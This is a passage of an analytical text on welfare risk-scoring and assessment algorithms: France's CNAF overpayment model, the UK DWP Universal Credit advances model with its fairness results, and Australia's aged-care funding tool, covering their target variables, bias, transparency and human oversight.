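Rotterdam and Amsterdam trained their models on people whom officials had already decided to investigate, which was the easiest fault to criticise. France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), avoids this fault by training its model on households that it checks at random. It has also published exactly what the model predicts, so others can examine its choice of target.

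CNAF's local offices pay 13.8 million households each month. The payments include child benefits, housing aid, a disability allowance, the *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA), which is a minimum income, and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners. The agency has used risk scores since 2010 and recalculates them every month. The system affects 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, according to an English text of the lawsuit that Amnesty International and 14 other organisations brought against it (Amnesty International, 2024).

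Staff choose whom to check from a list with the highest scores at the top. In 2024 the scores led to 166,000 checks. This was under 1% of all checks, because most are automatic comparisons with other organisations' records. But the scores led to 46% of the 91,000 home visits and other on-site checks. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes inspectors arriving unannounced, questioning neighbours and going through bank records.

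### How the code came out

The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2022) complained in an information request that CNAF had disclosed almost nothing about the variables in its risk score or their weights. Late that year the French commission on access to administrative documents supported the release of older versions. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* presents the code of two of them. The newspaper Le Monde, working with Lighthouse Reports, then obtained the full code for the models of 2010–2014 and 2014–2020. It also received the code of the model then in use, but with most variable names replaced by labels such as "variable_1".

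Le Monde also obtained a training manual that stated the target variable, which was useful because CNAF's public descriptions were unreliable. In 2023 the agency told the journalists that its goal was to sort files by complexity, not to "establish a risk score", but the manual described a model trained to predict overpayments. A former director had called the algorithm "the opposite of discrimination" on the grounds that nobody could explain why it picked a file.

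In January 2026 CNAF published a new model's code and a technical note. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) gives the target, the variables, their weights and the agency's reasons for choosing them.

### An overpayment of €600

The model predicts whether a household has been overpaid for at least six months, by at least €600 in total. Lighthouse Reports gave the figure as €600 a month, which would have meant at least €3,600 over six months, but CNAF's note specifies that €600 is the total, or about €100 a month. The previous model, built in 2018 and used from late 2019, had the same target. CNAF kept this target after considering alternatives, which the note does not name.

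As in Rotterdam, the target variable does not record intent, so an honest mistake can count the same as fraud. According to CNAF, all its checks are meant to find mistakes rather than fraud, except those from its national anti-fraud service. Staff classified 7% of the score-led checks in 2024 as fraud. Part of the manual's case for the target was that it "covers 98% of fraudulent payments", but a definition that covers nearly all fraud can still cover mostly honest mistakes.

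In CNAF's random sample, 18% of households had an overpayment of this kind. That would be about 2.5 million households nationally, about 15 times the number of checks selected by the score in 2024. The number of staff therefore determines how far down the list the checks go, as it did for the invented agency with a budget for 600 checks.

The €600 threshold has not changed since 2018, although benefits have risen with inflation. This makes the criterion slightly looser, and CNAF acknowledges that the new model will cover a wider population as a result.

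### How one household's score changes

CNAF uses logistic regression, which finds a weight for each characteristic so that the sum of the weights best separates past cases with the target outcome from those without it. A fixed formula, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns a household's sum *s* into a probability *p*.

The note gives the weights as odds ratios. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and an odds ratio is the number by which a characteristic multiplies those odds. An odds ratio of 2 raises a probability of 0.10 to about 0.18, because the odds go from 1/9 to 2/9.

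Suppose a single mother has no earnings, receives €900 a month in benefits and starts with a score of 0.10. The starting score is assumed, but the odds ratios in the table are CNAF's. They come from the part of the new model that covers the period since the agency began filling in people's income for them.

| Change in the invented household | Odds multiplied by | New score |
|---|---|---|
| She takes a job at 80% of the minimum wage and gets €200 a month in *prime d'activité* | 2.0 | 0.18 |
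| Her right to RSA changes twice within 24 months | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| She also earns something from self-employment | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Her child, who still lives at home, turns 20 | 2.1 | 0.60 |

Her score rises from 0.10 to 0.60 without any mistake on her part. If she reported every change correctly and on time, she owes nothing, but someone who declared the same changes and understated their earnings could have the same score. The score depends largely on what people declare, so a person who never mentioned being self-employed would avoid the increase for self-employment. A household that started at 0.10 and differed only in earning at least twice the minimum wage would score 0.04.

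Lighthouse Reports found a similar pattern in the 2014–2020 model, which had 33 variables. On average, a family with a stable income scored 0.33 and a working person on disability benefit scored 0.66. Across the checks for which CNAF released figures, 89% of the people selected scored 0.6 or more. Some of the model's weights were hard to explain. Recipients who had last emailed the agency three or four months ago scored higher than those who had last emailed it within the past two months or five months ago.

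The new model leaves out contacts with the agency and the results of earlier checks. CNAF also removed sex, address and nationality. The model omits disability benefits because they did not add enough to the prediction. In 2023 CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, had confirmed that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias. CNAF credits the changes to a new ethics procedure, though criticism after the release of the older code probably contributed.

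### What random selection corrects

CNAF trained its new model on 12,000 files from its random surveys of 2022 and 2023. The Cour des comptes, France's supreme audit institution, examines how representative these surveys are when it certifies the accounts of the family benefits system. Since the sample includes people whom nobody suspected, the model does not just reproduce inspectors' past suspicions. CNAF also keeps the model fixed for several years instead of retraining it on the results of the checks it prompts, which avoids the feedback loop in the Dutch childcare case.

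Not every French agency does this. The national employment agency trained its own scoring algorithm on 60,000 past checks, according to *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi* (Leclerc, 2026).

Random selection makes the labels representative of all recipients, but CNAF still decides which errors are labelled 1. Two invented households, whose errors each last six months, show the effect of the €600 minimum. The first should receive €75 a month and gets €150, so half of its benefit is wrong, but the error totals only €450 and its label is 0. The second receives €1,500 a month, of which €105, or 7%, is wrong. Its error totals €630, so its label is 1.

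CNAF acknowledges in its note that households with larger benefits are "mechanically" more likely to pass the €600 minimum. In the sample, 33% of households receiving over €1,400 a month had the target overpayment, compared with 10% of those receiving under €200. Since the largest benefits often go to people with low incomes or several children, a minimum in euros directs checks towards them even if they are no more careless than anyone else. A target based on the share of a benefit that was wrong would rank households differently. It would also recover less money per check, so an agency could reasonably prefer the target in euros. But choosing between them is a policy decision that a larger or more representative sample would not settle.

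### Errors in the claimant's favour

Households can also receive too little. CNAF says it aims to pay the right amount at the right time, but the score's target excludes underpayments. The invented agency in the first section also excluded them, without discussing the choice. CNAF's reasons are that overpayments are more common and last longer. It estimates that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. Underpayments are presumably corrected sooner because people who are missing money have more reason to complain.

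These are serious reasons, and few of the agencies in the earlier cases gave any. Still, CNAF's reasons do not justify leaving underpayments out entirely, because a household that waits a year for its money may fall behind on the rent even if the agency eventually pays. The figures also come from a survey of people who already receive benefits, so they don't cover anyone who never applied. CNAF says it separately uses its data to find people who may be entitled to benefits, notably *prime d'activité*.

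The agency has also pointed out that its checks help some claimants. A quarter of the money it corrected across all checks in 2024 was owed to recipients. But the score adds little to this. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for more than 700,000 score-led checks since 2019, and CNAF owed the household money in 17% of them. In random checks from 2016 and 2017, the share was about 15%. The periods differ, but a model trained only on overpayments should find underpayments about as often as random checks do. In the same score-led checks, 35% of households had to repay something, so about two in three owed nothing.

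### Complicated benefits and unstable incomes

Critics argue that the score penalises people for the circumstances that make them need benefits. In their view, someone with irregular work has more to declare and more chances to get it wrong, and then faces more checks. CNAF's own explanations of its variables largely support the point about errors. According to the note, *prime d'activité* requires frequent declarations of many kinds of income, with a high risk of misunderstanding, and RSA's rules are difficult to master. Among households receiving more than €250 a month in *prime d'activité*, 42% had the target overpayment, compared with 11% of those receiving none.

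The agency replies that it has limited staff and should send them where the errors are. It adds that the score selects fewer households with no income than random checks would, because people with nothing to declare make fewer mistakes. Both points are fair if the purpose is to find overpayments, but they do not show that checking people is the best way to deal with errors caused by difficult rules.

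CNAF's data offer some evidence that helping recipients with their declarations reduces overpayments. Only 6% of households whose files a guardian managed had the type of overpayment the model predicts. After allowing for the other variables, their odds of having one were 0.3 times those of households without a guardian. The agency attributes the difference to the help these people get with their declarations. People with guardians may differ from other recipients in ways the model's variables don't capture, so the same help might not work as well for everyone.

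Since March 2025, local offices throughout France have used data from employers and social security bodies to fill in most of the income on RSA and *prime d'activité* declarations. CNAF expects this to greatly reduce both overpayments and underpayments. It also plans to use the model to help prevent overpayments, but expects to put some of the staff time it saves into more checks selected by the risk score.

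Recipients can correct the income that the agency fills in. If they lower it by more than €150 a month on average in at least two declarations, and the unit responsible has not examined the corrections, the new model multiplies their odds by 2.9. This is the model's largest increase, tied with the one for benefits above €1,400 a month. CNAF suggests that these recipients may have misunderstood what to declare. But the training sample predates the reform, so the agency had to estimate the effect from differences between what people declared and what the income data showed. Someone who deliberately corrects a figure may be right more often than someone who filled in a blank form. The agency will only find out by checking these recipients, including some who only disputed a wrong figure.

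### The case before the Conseil d'État

In 2024 the 15 organisations asked CNAF's director to abolish the scoring system. He did not answer, which French law treats as a refusal, and in October they asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to overturn it. According to ANAS, the social workers' association among the claimants, their main argument is that the data processing is disproportionate to its aim of reducing overpayments. The claimants also allege discrimination. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, told the court in October 2025 that the algorithm was discriminatory. Ten more organisations, including trade unions and European digital rights groups, had joined the case by January 2026.

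European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' brief of 30 January, CNAF maintains that the score is not a decision, since staff can depart from the list and use other information. The claimants argue that in practice the score determines which files are checked, and cite minutes of CNAF's ethics committee according to which staff check nearly all the files in the top 1%.

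On discrimination, the claimants rely on a study by CNAF's own statisticians, who compared recipients with the highest 5% of scores with all recipients in 2024. Single mothers, unemployed people, RSA recipients and households with a member from outside the European Union were all overrepresented under both the 2018 model and the new one. As in the Dutch childcare case, removing nationality as a variable had not eliminated the difference. CNAF told the court that the study was neither reliable nor significant. It also wrote that its selection tends "by construction" to pick low-income households more often than better-off ones, which the claimants quote as an admission.

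CNAF defends its use of family and income data by arguing that it needs the same data to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that needing to know someone's income to pay them does not justify using it to decide whom to investigate. French law allows such distinctions if they serve a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. CNAF kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain its link to the target, but variables that describe need pass this test easily because the rules depend on need. Their justification then depends on whether finding overpayments of €600 is a good enough reason to score 32 million people.

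The organisations want the court to end the scoring altogether, so their claim is broad enough for it to consider why the target leaves out underpayments. The January brief, however, concentrates on the variables and on who gets high scores, and does not raise that question. The court could accept CNAF's aim of paying everyone the right amount without examining how much of that aim the target variable covers.

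The publication of the new code complicated the case. The claimants had challenged the 2018 model. When they filed the brief, they still did not have its full code, and CNAF had already replaced the model. They therefore asked the court, if it upholds the original refusal, to declare the system unlawful from January 2026 based on the new model. They also asked it to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling had appeared by early December.

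## Fraud models for Universal Credit in the United Kingdom

France's family benefits agency published the weights in its risk score. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays working-age benefits in the United Kingdom, will not even list the variables in its own fraud model, because it believes fraudsters could exploit them. But it has published some results by age and nationality, and MPs have questioned its officials in public about those results.

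The model screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment, and they repay it from later payments. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth about £0.8 billion in total, or about £570 each on average.

### Data matching and the advances model

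DWP also uses data matching, which compares what claimants declare with other records. This works well for the wages of employees on Universal Credit. Employers report pay to the tax authority every month, and Universal Credit uses the same definition of earnings, so DWP can adjust each payment almost automatically. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that overpayments on these wages were "virtually zero" (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025).

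Carer's Allowance, for people who look after someone with a disability, defines earnings differently from the tax data, so a mismatch only suggests that a claim may be wrong, and staff have to investigate. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) notes that DWP had investigated only about half of these alerts each year since 2020–21. If nobody investigated an alert, the carer's debt could keep growing. DWP also admitted that its guidance since 2015 had wrongly restricted when staff could average fluctuating earnings, which it thinks affected about 26,000 carers. Robodebt made the opposite error by averaging income where the law did not allow it.

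DWP has used the advances model since 2021–22. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's algorithm register, the model is trained to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent, with the outcomes of past requests as its target variable. DWP refers high-risk requests to an employee, who examines the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. The employee sees no risk score and also receives some low-risk requests, so a referral should not by itself suggest fraud.

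DWP used to suspend Universal Credit payments automatically when its software flagged them as suspicious, without waiting for a person to decide. In January 2024 Neil Couling, the director general responsible for fraud, told MPs that it had stopped doing this. According to Big Issue, he said the change followed feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

In its analysis, DWP counts a request as "fraudulent" if an employee refused it after the model flagged it. So if a genuine claimant can't produce the right document and the employee refuses the advance, DWP counts the referral as correct. If DWP then retrains the model with these refusals as labels, the model will learn to flag people who have trouble with paperwork, as the Dutch childcare model may have done.

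### From suspected fraud to a savings target

DWP's model originally had a fairly narrow purpose. DWP had begun to accept online requests for advances, and in 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO) found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £98–147 million, over 18 months. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes the model as one of several controls that followed. Couling told MPs that this kind of fraud often involved stolen identities, so the model more plausibly targeted deliberate fraud than the models in Rotterdam or France did.

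The model is now part of a much larger effort to reduce overpayments. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2% of benefit spending, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). At the December 2025 hearing, Schofield told the committee, which examines government spending, that a new official forecast implied a rate of 2.8% by 2028–29. The chair asked whether this was a new target. "This is what we are going for," Schofield replied. The forecasters had estimated what existing measures would achieve, and DWP adopted their estimate as its goal. In May 2026 the chair asked whether 2.8% was the lowest achievable rate, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

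The government has also committed to £14.6 billion in gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31, according to *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister's written answer. Schofield told MPs that anti-fraud measures should return £3 for every £1 spent.

The 2.8% covers only overpayments. DWP reports separately on underpayments and on money people could have received if it had known more about their circumstances. MPs ask about both, but reducing either would not bring DWP closer to 2.8%.

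The advances model contributes very little to these savings. Schofield (2025) told the committee in a letter after the hearing (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. DWP had earlier credited the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud. The NAO's 2020 figure for this fraud works out at £65–98 million a year, and DWP's estimate for 2024–25 was between zero and £60 million. The model's direct savings of at most £1.7 million a year can account for only a small part of such a fall. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the two estimates define fraud differently and DWP infers the later one from its wider fraud statistics rather than from a random sample of advances.

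### What the National Audit Office examines

The NAO audits DWP's accounts every year. By 2025 it had qualified its audit opinion for 37 years in a row because of the level of fraud and error in benefit spending. Schofield called this "a massive deal", and the committee's chair suggested that DWP and the NAO discuss how far overpayments would have to fall for the qualification to end. The audit opinion therefore gives DWP a strong reason to make reducing overpayments its main objective.

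In its July 2025 report, the NAO treats data analytics as a means to that end. It recommends that departments keep their tools under review so that they bring "the maximum fraud and error savings", and says public bodies need to investigate the right number of risky cases. That number depends on the threshold for flagging a case. An agency that followed this advice and counted only money would set a low threshold, as the invented agency did when it ignored the harm of false flags.

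The NAO reports that DWP's Targeted Case Review, in which staff check Universal Credit claims already in payment, covered about 1.15 million claims in three years and saved around £581 million. It does not report how many of those claims were correct. It also reports that matching carers' earnings saved £121 million and that DWP had left half the resulting alerts unexamined.

The July NAO report recommends that the government encourage public bodies to report how their analytics affect different groups. Another NAO report drew attention to the high referral rates for older claimants and non-UK nationals, which an MP raised at the hearing. But the July report also records officials' complaint that legal limits on profiling kept them from making full use of analytics, and it recommends that the government's anti-fraud body tell parliament whether the law needs updating.

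The NAO is also good at testing whether a tool meets the department's own aims. At the hearing, the committee's chair asked how DWP knew the advances model was good value without an estimate of its cost. Schofield answered that the model was a small part of DWP's work and still an experiment. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* puts DWP's spending on advanced analytics at about £70 million over three years, but that covered more than this model.

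In its reports on these systems, the NAO tests how well DWP reduces losses and takes the objective as given. This is partly because the National Audit Act 1983 lets it examine how economically, efficiently and effectively departments use their resources, but does not entitle it to question the merits of their policy objectives. Still, parliament did not choose the model's target variable or threshold, and the NAO could ask how many genuine claimants DWP checks for every fraud it finds as part of examining effectiveness. It did not ask departments to count these claimants in any of the ten recommendations in its July 2025 report.

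### The fairness analyses

DWP completed an 11-page fairness analysis of the model in February 2024 but did not publish it. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model referred and what happened afterwards.

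MPs also pressed for publication. According to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, Couling promised them in early 2025 that staff who did not run the system would oversee analyses that DWP could publish. In July DWP released its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how likely the model was to refer them and how likely those referrals were to end in refusal.

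| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 times | 1.22 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 times | 0.23 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
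| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

DWP considers a result good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it, since a group with more referrals should then also have more confirmed fraud. The model did badly on this test for everyone over 44. Few people over 65 can receive Universal Credit, and they made up 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49 for the oldest group is less alarming than it looks.

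Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to end in refusal as referrals of UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Whatever the actual refusal rate, the share of all applicants who had genuine claims but were flagged for checks must therefore have been at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals. DWP uses the accuracy of the flags as its second test, but Amsterdam chose to equalise this share instead.

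Couling told MPs that the model picked out older people because pensioners can't normally claim Universal Credit, although some qualify through a younger partner. An MP pointed out that the problem began at age 45. Couling replied that pensioners could have much younger partners, but this hardly explains the pattern, since the model referred couples slightly less often than single people.

DWP tested only age among the nine characteristics protected by British equality law. Claimants may decline to answer its questions about the others, and the share of claimants rated as high risk by the model who had given a usable answer was below DWP's 70% minimum. DWP therefore has no results for race, sex or disability in the legal sense, and it could not examine combinations such as older women. Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs, quoted by Trendall, that DWP "may have effectively created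 algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination".

DWP did show confidential material to the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens who settled in the UK before Brexit. The IMA (2026) reported that it was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. If so, the higher referral rate must come from other characteristics, as may have happened in the Dutch childcare model after officials removed nationality.

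### Why the department kept the model

DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination and that continuing to use the model was "reasonable and proportionate", though it promised to retrain the model. It argued that it had to protect public money, that a person always made the decision, and that the model found fraud about three times as often as random selection. The alternatives it discussed were doing nothing and making every claimant prove everything before receiving an advance.

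Its best argument is that a false flag does little harm. When staff approved a request that the model had referred, the median delay was one day. Such a delay is far less serious than a Robodebt demand or a stopped Dutch childcare benefit, and claimants once had to attend an appointment before they could get an advance. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out genuine claimants whom staff refused. Those claimants can apply again, and a refusal does not end their claim for Universal Credit.

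The comparison with random selection is harder to assess. DWP says it built its comparison sample from high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had been high-risk, the model could have done at most twice as well as the sample, even if every low-risk request was genuine. DWP must therefore have drawn the same fraction of each group or weighted the results, but it does not say which.

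The "three times" figure also does not give the share of the model's referrals that are fraudulent. If 2% of a random sample were fraudulent, about 6% of referrals would be fraudulent and 94% would be false flags. If 20% of the sample were fraudulent, about 60% of referrals would be fraudulent and 40% would be false flags. DWP has not published the fraud rate in its sample or the total number of referrals from which the 7,000 refusals came.

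DWP also had options besides checking nobody or everybody. It could have kept identity checks and other conventional controls without the model, and Schofield gave these controls most of the credit for reducing advances fraud. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small savings raised questions about whether the model was proportionate.

DWP has since renamed its fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment". Couling defended the change by arguing that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for example by falsely claiming to be disabled, so a model that finds them will appear to target disabled people. This could happen, but in DWP's own results the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than it referred others. Couling thought DWP should instead ask whether the model was better at finding fraudsters than at "snaring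 legitimate claimants in the net". Answering that good question would require the number of false flags. In July 2026, DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment under the new name.

### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

When DWP published the model's register entry in December 2025, it withheld 17 fields under a freedom of information exemption for material that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. DWP also went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

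DWP can reasonably withhold the variables, their weights and the threshold. A person using a stolen identity can change the details of a request and try again, and knowing which details raise the score would help them. This danger is greater in the UK than in France, where most of the households that the score selects have made honest mistakes in claims already being paid.

But DWP also withheld how often it uses the model and how much data it trained the model on. It is hard to see how a fraudster could use the number of referrals to avoid being referred. The fairness tables would help a fraudster more, because they show that people who report an illness are much less likely to be referred, yet DWP judged that it could safely publish them. Schofield also told MPs that DWP had simply written the 2025 assessment in a form it could publish, unlike the previous year's.

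Confidential scrutiny avoids the risk of revealing weaknesses. DWP has briefed MPs privately and shown material to the IMA. But a claimant cannot use a private briefing to challenge a refusal, and the IMA was looking at nationality, not at whether the savings justified the checks. The NAO has recommended that the government advise public bodies on how to publish details without revealing weaknesses. Selman notes that people can challenge a refused freedom of information request, but have no equivalent way to challenge what a department leaves out of the register.

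### Choosing claims for review

Targeted Case Review affects far more people than the advances model. About 6,000 staff, almost half of them employed by a contractor, reviewed 900,000 claims in a year. According to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, they ask claimants for evidence of their circumstances, and DWP recovers overpayments and sometimes imposes penalties or prosecutes. Couling told MPs in December 2025 that about 28% of reviews found an incorrect claim. At that rate, about 650,000 of the 900,000 reviews would find nothing wrong.

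In December 2024 a minister said that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these claims (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024). In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for different groups. A minister replied that DWP did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The minister did not mention the advances model, which refers requests to staff who decide whether to pay.

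Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions. The test was compatible with the October answer because DWP describes these reviews as accuracy checks, not fraud investigations, so an MP would have had to ask about reviews to learn about the model.

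If the new model raised the share of reviewed claims found to be incorrect from 28% to 40%, staff could find the same number of incorrect claims with 630,000 reviews instead of 900,000. But DWP has the staff for 900,000 reviews and a savings target that doesn't reward it for reviewing fewer people, so it may well carry out as many reviews as before and recover more money. *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, December 2026) reported that DWP had repeatedly reviewed a claimant although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

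DWP has also developed a model to find claimants who live with an undeclared partner. Couples receive less than two single people, and Couling told MPs that this rule saves about £40 billion. He also said that judging whether two people are a couple is subjective, since no record proves it, and that officials might reach a decision the claimant thinks is "completely wrong". A model trained on those decisions would learn how officials have judged relationships.

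## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm

DWP and the other agencies discussed so far used their systems mainly to find people who had been overpaid. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool is used to work out how much government-funded care an older person should get. Assessors use it for Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025 to help older people stay in their own homes. The people assessed are not under suspicion, and a wrong result leaves them with too little or too much care rather than a false debt. Since the programme began, assessors have had no legal power to change the funding level that the tool's algorithm produces.

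### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and answers set questions about the person's physical and mental abilities and their circumstances. A complex case can take three hours. Officials from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told a Senate hearing that assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors can type in free text, but the algorithm does not use it. Assessors use it to write a support plan once they know how much funding the person will get.

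The algorithm assigns each person to one of eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the best way to design such a tool is to record what care people who give different answers need, then check whether that care produces good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts read people's answers on a completed form and estimated how much support they would need, and the algorithm uses those estimates as its proxy for need.

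The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who oversees the system, thinks the algorithm gives too much weight to physical abilities. She explains in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program*, her July 2026 submission to the Senate, that it considers these first. A person with dementia who is physically able to shower and dress may therefore be heading for a low funding level before the algorithm takes the dementia into account, even if they can't safely do either alone. She also objects that the algorithm assigns a funding level without working out which services the person needs or what those services cost, so the person has to fit their care to the money.

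A separate algorithm determines how soon people get their funding. It gives one point each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, being Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, and being homeless or at risk of homelessness. An urgent need for home support adds two points, and a wait of more than six months in a small rural town or remote area adds one. People with five or more points are "urgent", those with four are "high", those with two or three are "medium", and everyone else is "standard".

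Suppose a widow in Sydney has dementia, lives alone and urgently needs help. She would score four points, which makes her high priority. The rules would class her as urgent only if she were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander or at risk of losing her home. If she lived with a husband too frail to look after her, she would score three points and face an estimated wait of six to seven months. At the end of 2025, 131,366 people were waiting for a place, and 129 were classed as urgent. The government aims to provide urgent care within a month. The Inspector-General of Aged Care points out that tighter criteria can delay the release of more places.

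Even people who reach the front of the queue may at first receive only 60% of their funding. In March 2026, 53,718 people were in this position. The government also decides how many places to release, so it could give everyone a generous funding level and still limit spending by making them wait.

### How assessors lost the override

Development of the tool began in 2020. In a small trial overseen by Flinders University in 2022, actors played older people and assessors could override the tool's result. The department's early guidance also promised an override, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the first framework, now depends on the system for her own support. She considers the final version a betrayal of what the designers intended, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool*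 (2026).

The Medical Republic reports that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of access to home support, told senators that the decision to use an algorithm had gone through the normal budget process that year. When they asked who had removed the override, he said the decision was "made by government".

An assessment delegate still makes the formal decision in each case but cannot change the algorithm's result. Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the delegate then served. Julia Atkinson, another official, answered that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers entered into it accurately represent the person.

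The department relies on the same distinction when it defends the tool. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the department attributed wrong results to the assessors. That may be right when an assessor has misunderstood an answer, but the person with dementia could receive too little even if every answer were correct, because of how the algorithm weighs the answers.

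### Consistency and cost

The government says it relies on the algorithm to make assessments consistent. Pugh told the hearing that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at level four, the highest under the old programme, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Some areas may have frailer residents, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

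An algorithm treats identical answers identically, but assessors can still differ in how they ask the questions and what they record. The Inspector-General warns that assessors miss things on the phone that they would notice in someone's home. Consistent funding may also be too low, as it would be for people with higher needs if a rule put every applicant on level 1.

It is harder to establish how far cost control was a reason. In the same statement, Pugh said that discretion had led to some people getting more funding than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent money under the old programme. Money also goes unspent when people can't find a provider. The department has said that aged care funding is limited and that standardisation lets it share out support consistently and equitably. The Inspector-General of Aged Care considers that many features of the programme serve to ration care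 and limit spending, whatever their other purposes.

For Robodebt, the Royal Commission had a ministerial briefing and Cabinet papers that connected averaging to a savings figure. No comparable document about the override is publicly known. The public record shows that the decision was part of a budget process and that officials thought assessors had been too generous, so cost was probably a reason, though this has not been proven.

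In July 2026 the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, claimed that restoring the override would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and lengthen waiting times by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. If the lower figure covers four years, the usual period for Australian budget estimates, it comes to about A$3,600 a year for each of the 420,000 places the government plans to have by mid-2027. Restoring the override would cost that much only if assessors moved a large share of people up a level.

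Rae also said the tool failed to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Both statements can be true only if assessors would raise funding for many people whom the algorithm had placed correctly. He may believe that, given what the department said about the old system. But if the assessors are right about even half of those people, billions of the savings come from giving them less care than they need.

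His point about waiting times is stronger. With a fixed budget, giving one person a higher level makes somebody else wait longer, and an assessor sitting with one applicant doesn't see the people in the queue. Neither an override nor a better algorithm would remove that conflict, because it comes from the size of the budget.

### Tests and review requests

The department says it ran 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the funding algorithm. But Liao reports evidence given at a Senate estimates hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before launch. These accounts are partly compatible because, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman later noted, the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing the questions can show whether assessors understand them, but not whether the final algorithm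 gives people enough money. The 2022 trial also couldn't show what would happen without an override, because assessors still had one.

Between November 2025 and early June 2026 the department received 989 requests to review decisions, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. It had finalised 606 of the 989.

| Outcome of review request | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
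| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Other or not stated | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of all finalised cases, and in 59% of the cases where it either affirmed or changed the decision. The second figure is a better measure of how well decisions held up on review. It doesn't indicate how sound the unchallenged decisions were, since people who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than most. The counts also don't show whether reviewers corrected the answers on the form or disagreed with the resulting level.

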